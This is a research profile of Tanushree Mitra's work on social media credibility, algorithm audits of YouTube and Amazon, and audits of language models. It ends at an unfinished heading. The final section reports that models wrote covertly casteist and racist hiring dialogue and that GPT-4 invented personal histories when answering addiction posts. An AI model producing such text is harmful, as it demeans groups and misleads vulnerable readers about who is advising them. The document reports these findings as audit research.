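# Tanushree Mitra's work on misinformation, algorithm audits and bidirectional human-AI alignment

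## From rating tweets to studying conspiracy communities, 2011 to 2022

Tanushree (Tanu) Mitra is a computer scientist who studies how false and misleading information spreads online, how people judge it, and how algorithms and AI systems affect both. She is an associate professor at the University of Washington's Information School in Seattle. According to her university page, she is also founding co-director of RAISE, the Center for Responsibility in AI Systems and Experiences. She began by studying tweets, then audited platforms such as YouTube, and now also studies AI systems that write text. This includes work on "bidirectional" alignment, in which people adapt as well as machines. Almost all of her research is joint work, and her students led many of the studies.

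Misinformation is false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them intends to deceive. A credibility judgement is a person's rating of how believable a claim or source is, which is not the same as whether it is true. A language model is a statistical model of text. In Mitra's early work, this was a set of weights on words. Today's large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Alignment means making an AI system act according to human intentions or values.

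Mitra came to misinformation research indirectly. Her 2020 curriculum vitae lists four years as a software engineer at the aluminium company Alcoa and a master's thesis on aggression in robots. She began her doctorate at Georgia Tech in 2011 under Eric Gilbert. Their first papers together dealt with gossip in workplace email and phrases that predict whether a Kickstarter campaign will reach its goal. She finished in 2017, taught at Virginia Tech until 2020, and then moved to the University of Washington, where she leads the Social Computing research group and joined the Center for an Informed Public, the university's misinformation research centre. Grass (2020), in *Tanu Mitra adds to 'powerhouse' studying misinformation*, quotes her calling herself "an unconventional computer scientist", because she usually starts from questions in psychology and sociology.

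### CREDBANK and perceived credibility

In the early 2010s, much research on Twitter rumours started from well-known rumours, such as those after the Boston Marathon bombing. Such studies can describe a famous rumour closely, but they cannot measure how common doubtful information is, because the researchers picked the cases for being doubtful. In *CREDBANK*, Mitra and Gilbert (2015) tried to avoid this problem by collecting whatever news events surfaced in a sample of Twitter over 96 days and asking people to rate all of them.

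They started with more than a billion tweets, collected as a continuous 1% sample of the world's tweets. Software kept the English ones and removed likely spam, such as tweets from accounts less than a day old. For every million tweets, a topic model (a program that groups words which tend to appear in the same tweets) produced 50 topics. The top three words of each topic became a Twitter search. The search "kobe, dwight, something", for instance, led to tweets about a quarrel between two basketball players.

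Many topics are only chatter, so ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether the tweets in each set of search results concerned a real occurrence at a particular time and place. A topic counted as an event if at least six of the ten said they did, and 1,049 of the 46,850 topics qualified.

Thirty workers then rated each event, usually while it was still unfolding. They opened the live search, read the tweets, chose one of five answers from "certainly inaccurate" (−2) to "certainly accurate" (+2), and gave a reason. Mitra and Gilbert settled on 30 after a pilot with 50 events, in which three university reference librarians stood in for experts. As they added workers, the workers' average rating tracked the librarians' more closely, until the gain levelled off at about 30. A companion experiment by Mitra, C. J. Hutto and Gilbert found that screening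 and training workers improved this kind of labelling more than elaborate schemes for combining or rewarding their answers did.

Everyone in this process, including the librarians, judged the events from the tweets without checking the facts. In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Social Media Credibility*, Mitra (2017) treats credibility as "a socially constructed definition of information accuracy" and explicitly declines to make claims about truth itself.

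The distinction matters for the study's best-known number. In 76.54% of events, at least 70% of the raters chose "certainly accurate". Mitra and Gilbert described the remaining 23.46% as not perceived to be credible, though they left out the word "perceived" in their introduction. In coverage that Mitra lists, *New Scientist* and *The Independent* went further, with headlines announcing that a quarter of everything on Twitter is false.

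But an event could land in the doubtful quarter even if all 30 raters thought it accurate, because at least 70% of them had to call it "certainly accurate". Twenty such votes and ten for "probably accurate" would fall short. One event about Syria and Islamic State drew 17 votes for "certainly accurate", 11 for "probably accurate" and two for "uncertain". No rater thought it inaccurate, yet it fell into the lowest of the four credibility classes that Mitra used in her thesis. The size of the doubtful group also depends heavily on the threshold. At 50%, fewer than 5% of events fall short, and at 80% about 45% do. Some events did look false to the raters, though clear cases were rare. In one, a hard hit in a college football game set off tweets that Baylor's kicker was dead, and half of the 30 raters chose "certainly inaccurate".

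### The wording of credible and doubtful events

With the ratings in hand, Mitra, Graham Wright and Gilbert asked whether the words in the tweets were enough to predict them. Their 2017 paper, *A Parsimonious Language Model of Social Media Credibility Across Disparate Events*, drew on a larger set of 1,377 events which, as Scientific American reported, took place between October 2014 and February 2015. The thesis sets out the method. For each event Mitra computed

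P = ("certainly accurate" ratings) ÷ (all ratings)

and sorted events into four classes: "perfect" credibility (P of 0.9 or more), "high" (0.8 to 0.9), "moderate" (0.6 to 0.8) and "low" (below 0.6).

She then counted how often about 9,660 words and other features occurred, separately for original tweets and for replies. The features came from 15 categories that earlier research had linked to certainty or doubt, including hedges (words that soften a claim), boosters (words that strengthen it), emotion words and expressions of anxiety. A regression gave each feature a weight for or against a higher class and set most weights to zero. It also accounted for how many tweets, replies and retweets an event drew and how long they were.

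Boosters and hedges went with higher or lower credibility depending on whether they appeared in an original tweet or a reply. Boosters such as "without doubt" in original tweets went with lower credibility, while "undeniable" in replies went with higher. Hedges in replies ("dubious", "suspects") went with lower credibility, but "appeared" and "to my knowledge" in original tweets went with higher. "Ha" and "joking" went with lower credibility in both, as did a large number of retweets, while longer replies went with higher credibility. Mitra interprets the replies as people working out together whether to believe a story.

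Some of the most heavily weighted words, such as "vibrant" and "sucky", had no obvious link to certainty. They may reflect the kind of event more than doubt about it, since reports of matches and award ceremonies are easy to believe.

Mitra summarizes the model's performance as 68% accuracy against a random baseline of 25%, but the two figures use different scoring rules. The model put 42.59% of events in exactly the right class. The 67.78% figure includes half a point for each miss by one class and a quarter of a point for each miss by two, while the random baseline got no partial credit. With partial credit, assigning every event to the same middle class would score about 64% or 65%. On exact matches, that method would score between 31% and 41%, depending on which of the thesis's figures for class sizes one uses.

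So wording carries some information about perceived credibility, but the gain over a trivial rule is small. The gain is smallest for low-credibility events, which a warning system would most need to detect. The model identified only about 12% of them exactly. Mitra wrote that the model was not fit to run on its own. Gilbert told Georgia Tech (2017) that, combined with other signals, it could be "an important building block of an automated system", which is a fairer description than the headline figure.

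In a later analysis of 1,138 events and 47 million tweets, the same three researchers found that events that repeatedly drew new bursts of attention tended to get lower ratings (a correlation of about −0.33). Mitra notes that the direction of causation is unclear. Doubt may bring people back to a story, or renewed attention may create doubt.

### Whose judgement counts

CREDBANK used librarians as its standard of expertise, and a study led by Md Momen Bhuiyan, one of Mitra's doctoral students at Virginia Tech, shows that the choice of expert matters. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 49 journalism students, 26 Upwork freelancers, three journalists and three climate scientists rate the same 50 articles on climate and the environment. With about 15 raters, either crowd's average ratings correlated at 0.9 with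 the journalists' ratings but only at 0.7 with the scientists'. Raters with less education, and those who were not Democrats, differed more from the experts. The two groups of experts differed because the scientists asked whether the claims were accurate and the evidence sound, while the journalists gave more weight to the publication's reputation. Reputation is easier for lay readers to recognise, which may be why the crowds agreed more with the journalists. However, the study had only three experts of each kind, and climate science is a field with unusually strong consensus.

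Mitra's thesis ended with ideas for tools that would make people read news more reflectively, such as by highlighting doubt in the replies to a tweet. Bhuiyan, Horning and colleagues (2021) built one such tool, *NudgeCred*, a browser extension that marked news tweets based on the standing of the source and the reactions of other users. The marks were nudges, design features that steer people without taking any choice away. The team drew up a list of 25 mainstream outlets and took 397 unreliable ones from Opensources.co, a curated list of websites. The extension left tweets from anyone else unmarked.

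An early version had only two marks, a yellow highlight for mainstream tweets that other users had questioned and a faded look for unreliable sources. In a two-week trial with 52 people, the yellow highlight backfired. People who saw it rated those tweets more credible than the control group did. The team suspected that yellow looked like an endorsement when nothing else stood out, so they added a green mark above it.

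For the main experiment, in the summer of 2019, they recruited 430 people in the United States, balanced by party. They randomly assigned each person to see nine tweets in a simulated feed with or without the nudges, and asked five questions about the credibility of each tweet. The table shows the average ratings, where higher means more credible. The last column shows Cohen's d, the size of the difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

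| Nudge | When it appeared | What the user saw | Without nudge | With nudge | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Mainstream source, no question in the replies | Green background | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Questionable | Mainstream source, at least one reply with a question mark | Yellow background and a count of questions | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Unreliable | Source on the unreliable list | Faded text and a stated reason | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

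All three shifts were in the intended direction and statistically significant, but they were small, and the yellow one was tiny. People in the control group already trusted the unreliable sources less, so the nudges mostly widened an existing gap. Ratings were linked much more strongly to how interesting people found a story than to the nudges. The team found no sign that party, political cynicism or distrust of the media changed the effect of the nudges. That is encouraging for a tool of this sort, though a study of 430 people could have missed a difference.

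Bhuiyan and colleagues measured whether people followed the labels, not whether their ratings became more accurate. The labels were crude by design, so a reader asking "When did this happen?" under an accurate report was enough to turn it yellow.

Twelve people used the extension on their own Twitter feeds for five days. Nine liked it overall, but seven doubted that questions in replies were a fair test. One pointed out that the *New York Times* has many hostile readers who will question it, while Fox News has a more uniform audience that mostly will not. Another admitted to assuming that tweets with no colour were valid. The team had hoped to run a large trial on Twitter itself, but the platform repeatedly blocked their research account.

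### Conspiracy communities, hate groups and fact-checkers

From 2018 Mitra also studied groups whose members share and build up doubtful beliefs together. With Mattia Samory, then a visiting postdoctoral scholar, she examined conspiracy discussions on the forum site Reddit, including how they change after dramatic events. Shruti Phadke, another doctoral student, then led a study with them on who joins conspiracy communities. They identified about 30,000 Reddit users who joined one of 56 such communities and matched them with similar users who never did. Direct exchanges with existing members, and marginalisation in other parts of Reddit, predicted joining better than individual traits did. In 2022 the three followed 36,000 users after they joined and found four paths: engagement stayed high, rose, fell or stayed low. Users whose engagement fell kept to narrower conspiracy topics and took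 part in a wider range of other groups.

Phadke and Mitra also compared what 72 hate groups posted on Facebook and on Twitter. On Facebook the groups appealed to fear and presented themselves as victims, while on Twitter they lectured about the supposed faults of the people they targeted and called for changes in policy. Grass reports that the researchers concluded the groups often used Facebook to radicalise and recruit, and Twitter to reach a more diverse following. A second study sorted nearly 4,900 Facebook pages and groups that shared links from extremist websites into five roles: educators, solicitors (who ask for money and participation), flamers, motivators and sympathisers. Educators and solicitors tended to stay in their roles, while flamers and motivators often became sympathisers.

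All of this work is observational, meaning that the researchers recorded what people did without intervening. It can establish what came first, but matching can rule out only the differences the researchers thought to measure. Someone already drifting towards conspiracy theories may seek out people who believe them, in which case the conversations would be a result of the drift, not its cause. The claim about recruitment has a similar weakness, since it is based on what the groups posted and not on a count of the people they won over. NudgeCred could provide stronger evidence about cause because it assigned people at random, but it would be unethical to assign people to befriend conspiracy theorists.

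For a study published in 2022, Mitra and Prerna Juneja, who also worked on the group's platform audits, interviewed 26 people from 16 fact-checking teams and organisations on four continents. They included fact-checkers, editors, researchers and social media managers. Much of the software for fact-checking automates the checking of single claims, but the interviewees depended at least as much on one another and on access to information. Some spent their time on long campaigns for better public information, which no claim-checking tool would shorten. Juneja and Mitra concluded that better fact-checking would require civic and institutional changes as well as better tools.

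## Auditing YouTube and Amazon for misinformation, 2019 to 2025

In her early studies, Mitra looked at what people post and believe. In 2019 her group also began to test what platforms show them. An algorithm audit is a controlled test in which auditors vary a system's inputs and record its outputs without seeing its code. Prerna Juneja, who also interviewed the fact-checkers, worked on all four audits described here, three of YouTube and one of Amazon. A central worry behind the audits was the filter bubble, in which a user's past activity makes a platform show them more of the same kind of content.

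### How a sock-puppet audit works

Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020) conducted the first of these audits, on YouTube, and reported it in *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*. They used sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users and let auditors control the account history. Juneja's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation* (2023), describes the method most fully.

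The researchers took conspiracy theories from Wikipedia's lists and dropped any whose truth was unsettled, such as those about the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370. They then used Google's search statistics to choose the five topics that Americans had looked up most on YouTube from 2016 to 2018: the 9/11 attacks, chemtrails (the belief that aircraft trails contain harmful chemicals), the flat earth, faked moon landings and vaccines. They compiled 49 queries, such as "9/11 inside job" and "is the earth flat", from popular searches and YouTube's suggestions.

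Next they created accounts that differed in one respect at a time. Eight new accounts covered two genders and four age groups, and all searched from the same place in California with the same browser version. To test the effect of location, the team compared a state where a topic was popular with one where it was not (Montana and New Jersey, for the flat earth). The bots waited 20 minutes between searches because earlier research had found that one Google search can affect the next for about 11 minutes.

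Another 150 accounts, 30 for each topic, first built up a watch history of 20 popular videos that all promoted the conspiracy theory, all debunked it or all took no side. The bots recorded the top 20 search results, the "up next" video that YouTube plays automatically and the top five recommendations beside each video. They collected 56,475 videos, of which 2,943 were unique.

Two researchers labelled each video as promoting misinformation (+1), neutral (0) or debunking it (−1). More than half of the videos had nothing to do with conspiracy theories, and these counted as neutral. The final step was to compare the labels between groups of accounts.

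For search results, the team also devised a score that gives more weight to the top of the page. If n is the number of results and x₁ is the label of the first result, x₂ of the second and so on, then

score = [x₁ × n + x₂ × (n − 1) + … + xₙ × 1] ÷ [n(n + 1) ÷ 2]

Suppose a search returns a video promoting misinformation, then a neutral one, then a debunking one. The score is (1 × 3 + 0 × 2 − 1 × 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.33. Swapping the promoting and debunking videos changes the score to −0.33, while a plain average would be zero in both cases. Scores range from −1 (all debunking) to +1 (all promoting). A score near zero can come from a mix of promoting and debunking videos or from a page of irrelevant ones.

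### The first YouTube audit and its replication

For new accounts, age, gender and location made no significant difference to the amount of misinformation in search results. Once accounts had a history, the amount in their recommendations differed by age in two comparisons, by location in one and by gender in several. Where gender mattered, male accounts received more misinformation in all but one comparison, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

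These demographic findings are weak because each combination of age and gender had only one account per topic and type of history. The age test for flat earth, for example, counted 800 recommended videos from only eight accounts. Some of the gender results compare one male account with one female account. A later team found that even identical bots shared only about 70% of their recommended videos, so two accounts can differ a good deal by chance.

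Watch history had a clearer effect. *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content* (Juneja and Mitra, 2020), a short version of the study, reported a filter bubble in recommendations for every topic except vaccines. The detailed results are less consistent. For 9/11, accounts that had watched videos promoting misinformation got more of it than both other groups, in the "up next" slot and in the top five. For flat earth, they got more in the "up next" slot but less in the top five.

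YouTube had promised early in 2019 to act against vaccine misinformation, and accounts that watched anti-vaccine videos received more debunking recommendations than other accounts. Their search results contained slightly more misinformation, but this difference barely reached statistical significance, did so in only one of five topics, and disappeared when the researchers used the rank-weighted score.

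In March 2021, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues in Slovakia repeated much of the experiment for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021). They used the same five topics and the same scores, with ten bots per topic. Each bot watched 40 videos promoting misinformation and then 40 debunking it, and searched after every second video.

They had expected an improvement, since YouTube had tightened its policies in the meantime, but they found no significant overall change. The average search score was −0.46 in 2019 and −0.42 in 2021, so debunking videos still outweighed promoting ones. The recommendation score barely changed, from −0.07 to −0.04. Vaccine results, however, got worse in both search and recommendations. Among vaccine recommendations, the share of promoting videos rose from 1% to 8% and that of debunking videos fell from 29% to 9%.

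Tomlein and colleagues found no filter bubble in search. After the bots watched 40 videos promoting misinformation, their search results contained slightly less misinformation than at the start. Their recommendations contained more overall, and the change was significant for 9/11 and vaccines. The table gives the average label of the top ten recommendations at three points in the experiment.

| Topic | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
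|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

The team concluded that watching debunking videos can "burst" a filter bubble. That is plausible, but the figures may exaggerate the effect because recommendations depend partly on the video they appear beside. The last column comes from pages showing debunking videos, while the other two come from pages showing promoting ones. The first audit has the same problem, because it compared recommendations beside promoting videos with those beside neutral and debunking ones. The change from the first column to the second is a better test of a filter bubble, because the type of video on screen stays the same. For 9/11, the share of promoting recommendations rose from 14% to 43%. Watch history can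 therefore matter a lot for some topics, but neither audit supports the idea that YouTube as a whole pulls people into conspiracy theories.

### Vaccine misinformation on Amazon

A shop earns money when someone buys a misleading book, so its incentives differ from those of a video site. Juneja and Mitra ran two experiments on Amazon's American site during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and reported them in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021).

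In May 2020, logged-out bots ran 48 vaccine-related searches on Amazon on each of 15 days. They sorted the results using each of Amazon's five sorting options and kept the top ten each time, which gave 36,000 results. Of these, 10.47% promoted health misinformation and 8.99% debunked it. Most of the rest were neutral or unrelated to health. The products that promoted misinformation were mainly books, but also included T-shirts with anti-vaccine slogans and supplements that claimed, without official approval, to cure diseases.

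The gap between the two percentages is small, and both depend on the choice of queries. Some queries, such as "anti vaccine books", are requests for misinformation. The plain query "vaccine" is more worrying, because it scored 0.99 out of a possible 1 in one of the sort orders. The Amazon score puts even more weight on the first result than the YouTube score does, and the three-video example above would score 0.5 on it. Sorting by customer reviews produced the most misinformation on average, while sorting by newest arrivals favoured products that debunked it.

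Recommendations on product pages were more lopsided, with about 13% promoting misinformation and 2% debunking it. Misinformation was most common on pages for misleading products, but it was also more common on pages for debunking products than on neutral ones, so a shopper looking at a book in favour of vaccines could see several against them. Sellers also paid Amazon to advertise some of these products, and the researchers counted 98 misleading items among the sponsored recommendations.

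The second experiment, in August 2020, used 40 accounts over seven days. Some only searched for a product, while others clicked on it, added it to the cart, marked a favourable review as helpful or followed its author. Each account stuck to one kind of product: misleading, neutral or debunking. The researchers also ran control accounts with identical twins to tell personalisation from random variation. Even the twins got different results under Amazon's default sort order, so the researchers could not separate the two there. They found no personalisation of search under the other sort orders they tested.

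Amazon's homepage changed only for accounts that clicked on products. When accounts clicked on misleading books, every homepage recommendation the researchers sampled was misleading by the fourth day. Accounts that also added these books to the cart saw a smaller share of misinformation. Juneja and Mitra took this to mean that Amazon recommends products more aggressively when a user shows interest but no intention to buy.

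Clicks may have ranked above carts because the two groups saw different mixtures of recommendations. Amazon shows a row called "Inspired by your shopping trends" only to people who have bought something or put it in the cart. The study also had only two accounts for each combination of action and product type. The increase in misinformation after clicking on misleading books is well supported, but the ranking of clicks above carts is much less certain.

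### Real users and YouTube's election policy

Few real users resemble a bot that has watched only conspiracy videos. Real users subscribe to channels and have spent years watching music and football as well as politics. If filter bubbles form only around bots' artificial viewing histories, we can learn little from them about ordinary viewers.

To meet this objection, Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, recruited 99 Americans who used YouTube for news about the 2020 presidential election. About 39% were Democrats, 34% independents and 26% Republicans. The researchers wanted to know whether YouTube had kept its promise to remove false claims about that election and to stop them from surfacing prominently.

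For nine days, a browser extension used the participants' accounts to run 88 searches and play 45 videos that supported, opposed or took no side on claims of election fraud. After each video, it followed YouTube's "up next" suggestion five times in a row. It did the same in a private window, where YouTube does not use the account's history. The extension worked in the background and deleted the history it had created so that it would not worsen participants' recommendations.

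YouTube hardly personalised its search results, and for 84 of the 88 queries they leaned towards debunking videos. The lean was stronger for queries about fraud than for general election queries, which suggests that YouTube had paid special attention to the fraud queries. The exceptions included "voting machine fraud" and "ballots thrown out".

The "up next" suggestions varied much more from person to person. Videos that supported fraud claims led to more misinformation than other videos did, whatever the participant's politics, but the amount was small. In chains that began with supporting videos, fewer than 2% of steps went from one supporting video to another. Opposing videos led to other opposing videos far more often.

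The pattern that Juneja and colleagues call a filter bubble seems to have depended on the video the chain started from, not on the person's earlier viewing. In their own results, private windows contained just as much misinformation as logged-in ones, although the particular videos were different. Amazon's product pages similarly linked misleading books to one another for visitors with no history. Both systems may be recommending items that resemble the one on screen. If so, clearing one's history would do little to reduce misinformation, and a platform would have to change which items it links together.

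Using real accounts does not make an audit fully realistic. The participants supplied their histories, but the extension chose what to search for and watch. It also started from some of the most viewed videos, and YouTube may have manually adjusted the recommendations shown beside them.

YouTube has since dropped the rule that the researchers tested. In June 2023, less than two months after they presented the paper, it announced that it would stop removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 and earlier presidential elections. It kept its bans on misleading people about when, where or how to vote and on encouraging them to interfere with an election. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that YouTube would give creators it had banned for repeatedly breaking its former election and COVID-19 rules a chance to rejoin. The audit therefore describes how YouTube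 enforced a policy around 2022, not what a viewer would find today.

### COVID-19 searches in two countries

The earlier audits all took place in the United States, where journalists and politicians watch the platforms most closely. In *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2024) compared YouTube searches about COVID-19 in the United States and South Africa. They placed bots in three locations in each country and ran 48 queries for ten days, sorting the results in four ways. Nearly a third of the top ten results contained misinformation, and the South African bots received significantly more than the American ones.

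The overall share depends on the queries and sort orders, as it did on Amazon. The choice of searches less easily explains the difference between the countries, because the bots made the same searches in both. But the supply of local videos and what local viewers choose to watch may also differ, so the result does not show that YouTube neglects South Africa.

### Audits as a way to hold platforms to account

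Platforms rarely let outsiders read their code, and researchers cannot easily verify what companies report about themselves. Researchers can audit a platform without its permission, and the results give critics figures to cite. Juneja reports that Adam Schiff, then a US representative, cited the Amazon study in a letter asking the company to deal with vaccine misinformation. Staff of a House subcommittee also interviewed her about the study. With PesaCheck, an African fact-checking organisation, she later built YouCred, a tool that generates YouTube searches and helps fact-checkers label what they find. PesaCheck used it during a nine-month trial.

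Official access to data has improved since the first audits. YouTube's research programme gives approved academics wider access to information about public videos, but does not show what the site recommends to a particular person. Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has also let vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, including YouTube and Amazon's store. Their research must concern risks within the EU, so a study of American election claims might not qualify. External audits remain useful even where internal data are available, because researchers can use them to check what a company hands over.

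An audit can show that results have changed without showing why. Tomlein and colleagues found that new videos accounted for part of the change in their 2021 figures. Some chemtrail searches, for instance, now returned a Lana Del Rey song with "chemtrails" in its title. A company could reasonably say that its algorithm had not changed, and an outside auditor would have trouble proving otherwise. Repeated audits would help, but people have to label the videos each time.

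That labelling takes judgement. In the election study, two annotators still disagreed about a third of a trial set of 196 videos after several discussions. The team then consulted more researchers and refined its rules, but everyone who helped write them was left or centre-left. For example, a news channel's broadcast of a hearing about voter fraud without comment counted as supporting misinformation, though a conservative annotator might have called it neutral.

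The team trained a program to do most of the labelling for about 47,000 videos. It was right 91% of the time, but it put fewer than 1% of the videos in the supporting class, so even a small rate of false alarms among the other videos could distort the count for that class. Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) also used automatic labelling in *Auditing YouTube’s Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, a longer article by the Slovak team.

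None of these audits measured whether anyone believed what the platforms showed. Bots have no beliefs, and the participants in the election study did not have to watch the videos playing in the background. To find out how much harm a recommendation does, researchers would need to measure exposure and belief in the same people.

Auditors have since begun to test AI systems that write an answer instead of listing videos. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) checked 11,943 pairs of claims and cited YouTube videos from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to see whether each video supported its claim.

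## Testing language models for covert harm, health myths and values, 2024 to 2026

Researchers auditing YouTube record which existing videos the site picks, whereas a language model writes new text, which can differ each time it gets the same prompt. Auditors can still change one detail of the input and compare the outputs, as Mitra's group did with its sock-puppet accounts, but they have to collect many answers to each prompt and label the new text. In most of its studies, the group uses another language model to do the labelling.

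### Covert harm in conversations about job applicants

In *They are uncultured*, Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested what language models write when coworkers discuss a job applicant's race or caste. Caste is a hereditary social rank, and caste discrimination is still widespread in Indian hiring. Most earlier research on language model bias dealt with race and gender.

The researchers gave each model the opening of a dialogue between two colleagues about a job applicant. In the race version, the colleagues were White and the applicant was Black. In the caste version, the colleagues were Brahmins, a historically powerful group, and the applicant was a Dalit, from a group long confined to menial work. The opening mentioned the applicant's group, and the model wrote the rest without being instructed to express prejudice. The team collected 1,920 conversations, 30 for each combination of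 eight models, four occupations (software developer, doctor, nurse and teacher) and two kinds of identity.

They looked for seven kinds of harm, most of them taken from social psychology:

- stereotyping the applicant
- questioning the group's morality
- questioning its competence
- treating it as a threat to the colleagues' safety or resources
- treating it as a threat to their values
- treating it as inferior
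- reducing the applicant's chance of the job because of the group

Much of this harm involved no rude words. One model wrote, "But we can't have a Dalit teaching our children." Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxic comments, scored most of the conversations too low to trigger human review.

At least one harm appeared in 68.85% of the caste conversations and 47.81% of the race conversations. All six open models, which anyone can download, produced harms in both. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced harms only in caste conversations, perhaps because its developers had done more to prevent racism than caste bias. GPT-4 Turbo rarely produced harm in either.

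However, GPT-4 Turbo also labelled the conversations. Three researchers had labelled 100 conversations by hand, and the team tried 31 prompts before choosing the one that best reproduced their labels. With that prompt, the model matched the researchers' labels 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the harm. These figures are probably a little high, because the team chose the prompt using the same 100 conversations. A random sample of that size would also contain only about a dozen conversations by GPT-4 Turbo, too few to show whether it judged its own writing leniently.

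Writing dialogue for a prejudiced character is also different from making a hiring decision. The researchers defined the stereotyping category as any conversation that "involves" stereotyping, which could include one where the second colleague objects. All eight models date from 2023, and the overall percentages mostly describe small open ones, so they are a poor guide to what current systems write. The gap between caste and race is more useful because it shows that a model can pass a test designed around American prejudices and fail the same test adapted to Indian ones.

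### Opioid myths on Reddit and in GPT-4's replies

People with opioid use disorder, an addiction to drugs such as heroin or fentanyl, often seek advice online because they face stigma elsewhere. Doctors treat the disorder with medicines such as methadone and Suboxone, which contain opioids. A common myth is that this treatment merely replaces one drug with another.

Mittal, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Online Myths on Opioid Use Disorder*, compared the advice people get on Reddit with a language model's answers. They took 70,149 posts asking about the disorder, all written before the release of ChatGPT, and the top-voted reply to each, then had GPT-4 answer the same posts in the role of an active Reddit user. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to flag replies that promoted or countered any of five myths. The table shows the percentage of replies it flagged.

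| Myth | Reddit, promoting | Reddit, countering | GPT-4, promoting | GPT-4, countering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication only replaces one drug with another | 1.44 | 1.58 | 0.26 | 3.17 |
| Addiction is a moral failing, not a treatable disease | 1.24 | 3.02 | 0.11 | 16.54 |
| The goal of treatment is to stop all opioids | 0.22 | 2.84 | 0.09 | 4.77 |
| Only certain kinds of people become addicted | 2.27 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 2.28 |
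| Physical dependence is the same as addiction | 1.32 | 2.73 | 0.10 | 8.39 |

GPT-4 promoted every myth less often than Reddit users did and countered every myth more often. Reddit users promoted the last myth at about 13 times GPT-4's rate.

The exact rates are less certain. For each myth, the team checked the classifier against 100 randomly chosen replies and reported F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.84. (F1 measures the overlap between two sets of labels, from 0 to 1.) If the rates in the table are right, a sample of 100 would contain about one reply promoting the myth, or none, so the check provides little evidence of how well the classifier found such replies. Still, the gap is wide and in the same direction for all five myths, so the basic comparison is probably sound.

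Mittal and colleagues also reported that replies promoting myths sounded more trustworthy and authoritative, but the difference was tiny. For the first myth, Reddit replies promoting it averaged 0.031 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.028 for replies countering it.

Few of GPT-4's replies contained myths, but some were still unsafe or misleading. One included the instruction "Get off Suboxone". Others included an invented personal history. One of these began "Take it from me" and accurately corrected a myth about addiction, but it was misleading about who was giving the advice. The prompt encouraged this by giving GPT-4 the role of a Reddit user, so an ordinary chatbot answer might read differently.

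Mitra also co-wrote *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025), which used GPT-4's replies to 112 posts of this kind.

In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) started from the fact that people in a support group want more than correct information. They compiled the norms of five Reddit communities for recovery from opioid use, drawing on the communities' written rules, 61 research articles, and comparisons of the highest- and lowest-scored replies to the same posts. They then used Llama 3, a model from Meta, to judge whether GPT-4's replies to posts from these communities followed each norm.

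About 85% of the replies avoided overloading the reader with information, and 60% offered reassurance. But 35% gave directive advice, against the communities' norms, and 40% offered support that did not fit what the person needed. Expert reviewers also found problems in some replies that followed the norms, such as too much validation for someone in distress. The norm of sharing lived experience is particularly difficult because a language model can follow it only by inventing an experience.

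The paper appeared in March 2026 but tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Its percentages may not hold for newer models, but the problem with lived experience will remain with any model.

### Sorting easy videos from hard ones

Labelling videos by hand had limited the group's earlier YouTube audits. *MYTHTRIAGE* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) used language models for most of the labelling in a study of eight opioid myths, including the five above.

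Six clinical researchers labelled each of 310 videos as supporting each myth, opposing it or doing neither. The team tested how well ten language models could match these labels using only each video's title, description, tags and transcript. GPT-4o did best, so the team had it label 1,466 more videos and used the results to train a much smaller model for each myth.

In the finished system, the small model labels every video first. It passes a video to GPT-4o if its confidence is below a set threshold or if it chose a label it often got wrong in testing. The system's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 depending on the myth, with a median of 0.81. GPT-4o alone scored 0.82 to 0.87.

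The team needed 1.3 million labels for about 164,000 recommended videos, and only 5.4% of the decisions went to GPT-4o. The table compares the cost with the team's much higher estimates for the alternatives.

| Method | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, with GPT-4o for hard cases | $1,282 | about 300 hours |
| GPT-4o for everything | $21,800 | about 1,240 hours |
| Experts for everything | $59,500 | about 8,209 hours |

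The figure for experts assumes the US federal minimum wage, so clinicians would cost far more.

The accuracy figures, however, come from expert-labelled videos, which were a different mix from the recommended ones. The team had chosen them to include many that were likely to discuss the myths, and for one myth GPT-4o handled 67% of them. Most of the recommended videos neither supported nor opposed the myths, and the small model handled nearly all of them alone. A further check on 100 videos gave reassuring macro F1 scores of 0.77 to 1, but 100 videos can contain only a few examples of a rare myth.

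About 20% of YouTube's search results supported a myth and 30% opposed one. For kratom, a drug that some promote as a safe alternative to opioids, 36% supported a myth and 22% opposed one. As in the group's earlier audits, these shares depend on the sort order. About three-quarters of the results came from sort orders other than YouTube's default, and those results leaned further towards myths than the default results did.

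As recommendations moved away from the subject, the share supporting a myth fell from 4.9% at the first step to 0.3% at the fifth. But the supporting videos that remained led to one another more often, with the share of such links rising from 12.7% to 22.2%. Jung and colleagues collected these data without user accounts, so the results do not show what someone with a history of watching such videos would see.

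### Comparing people's values with models' values

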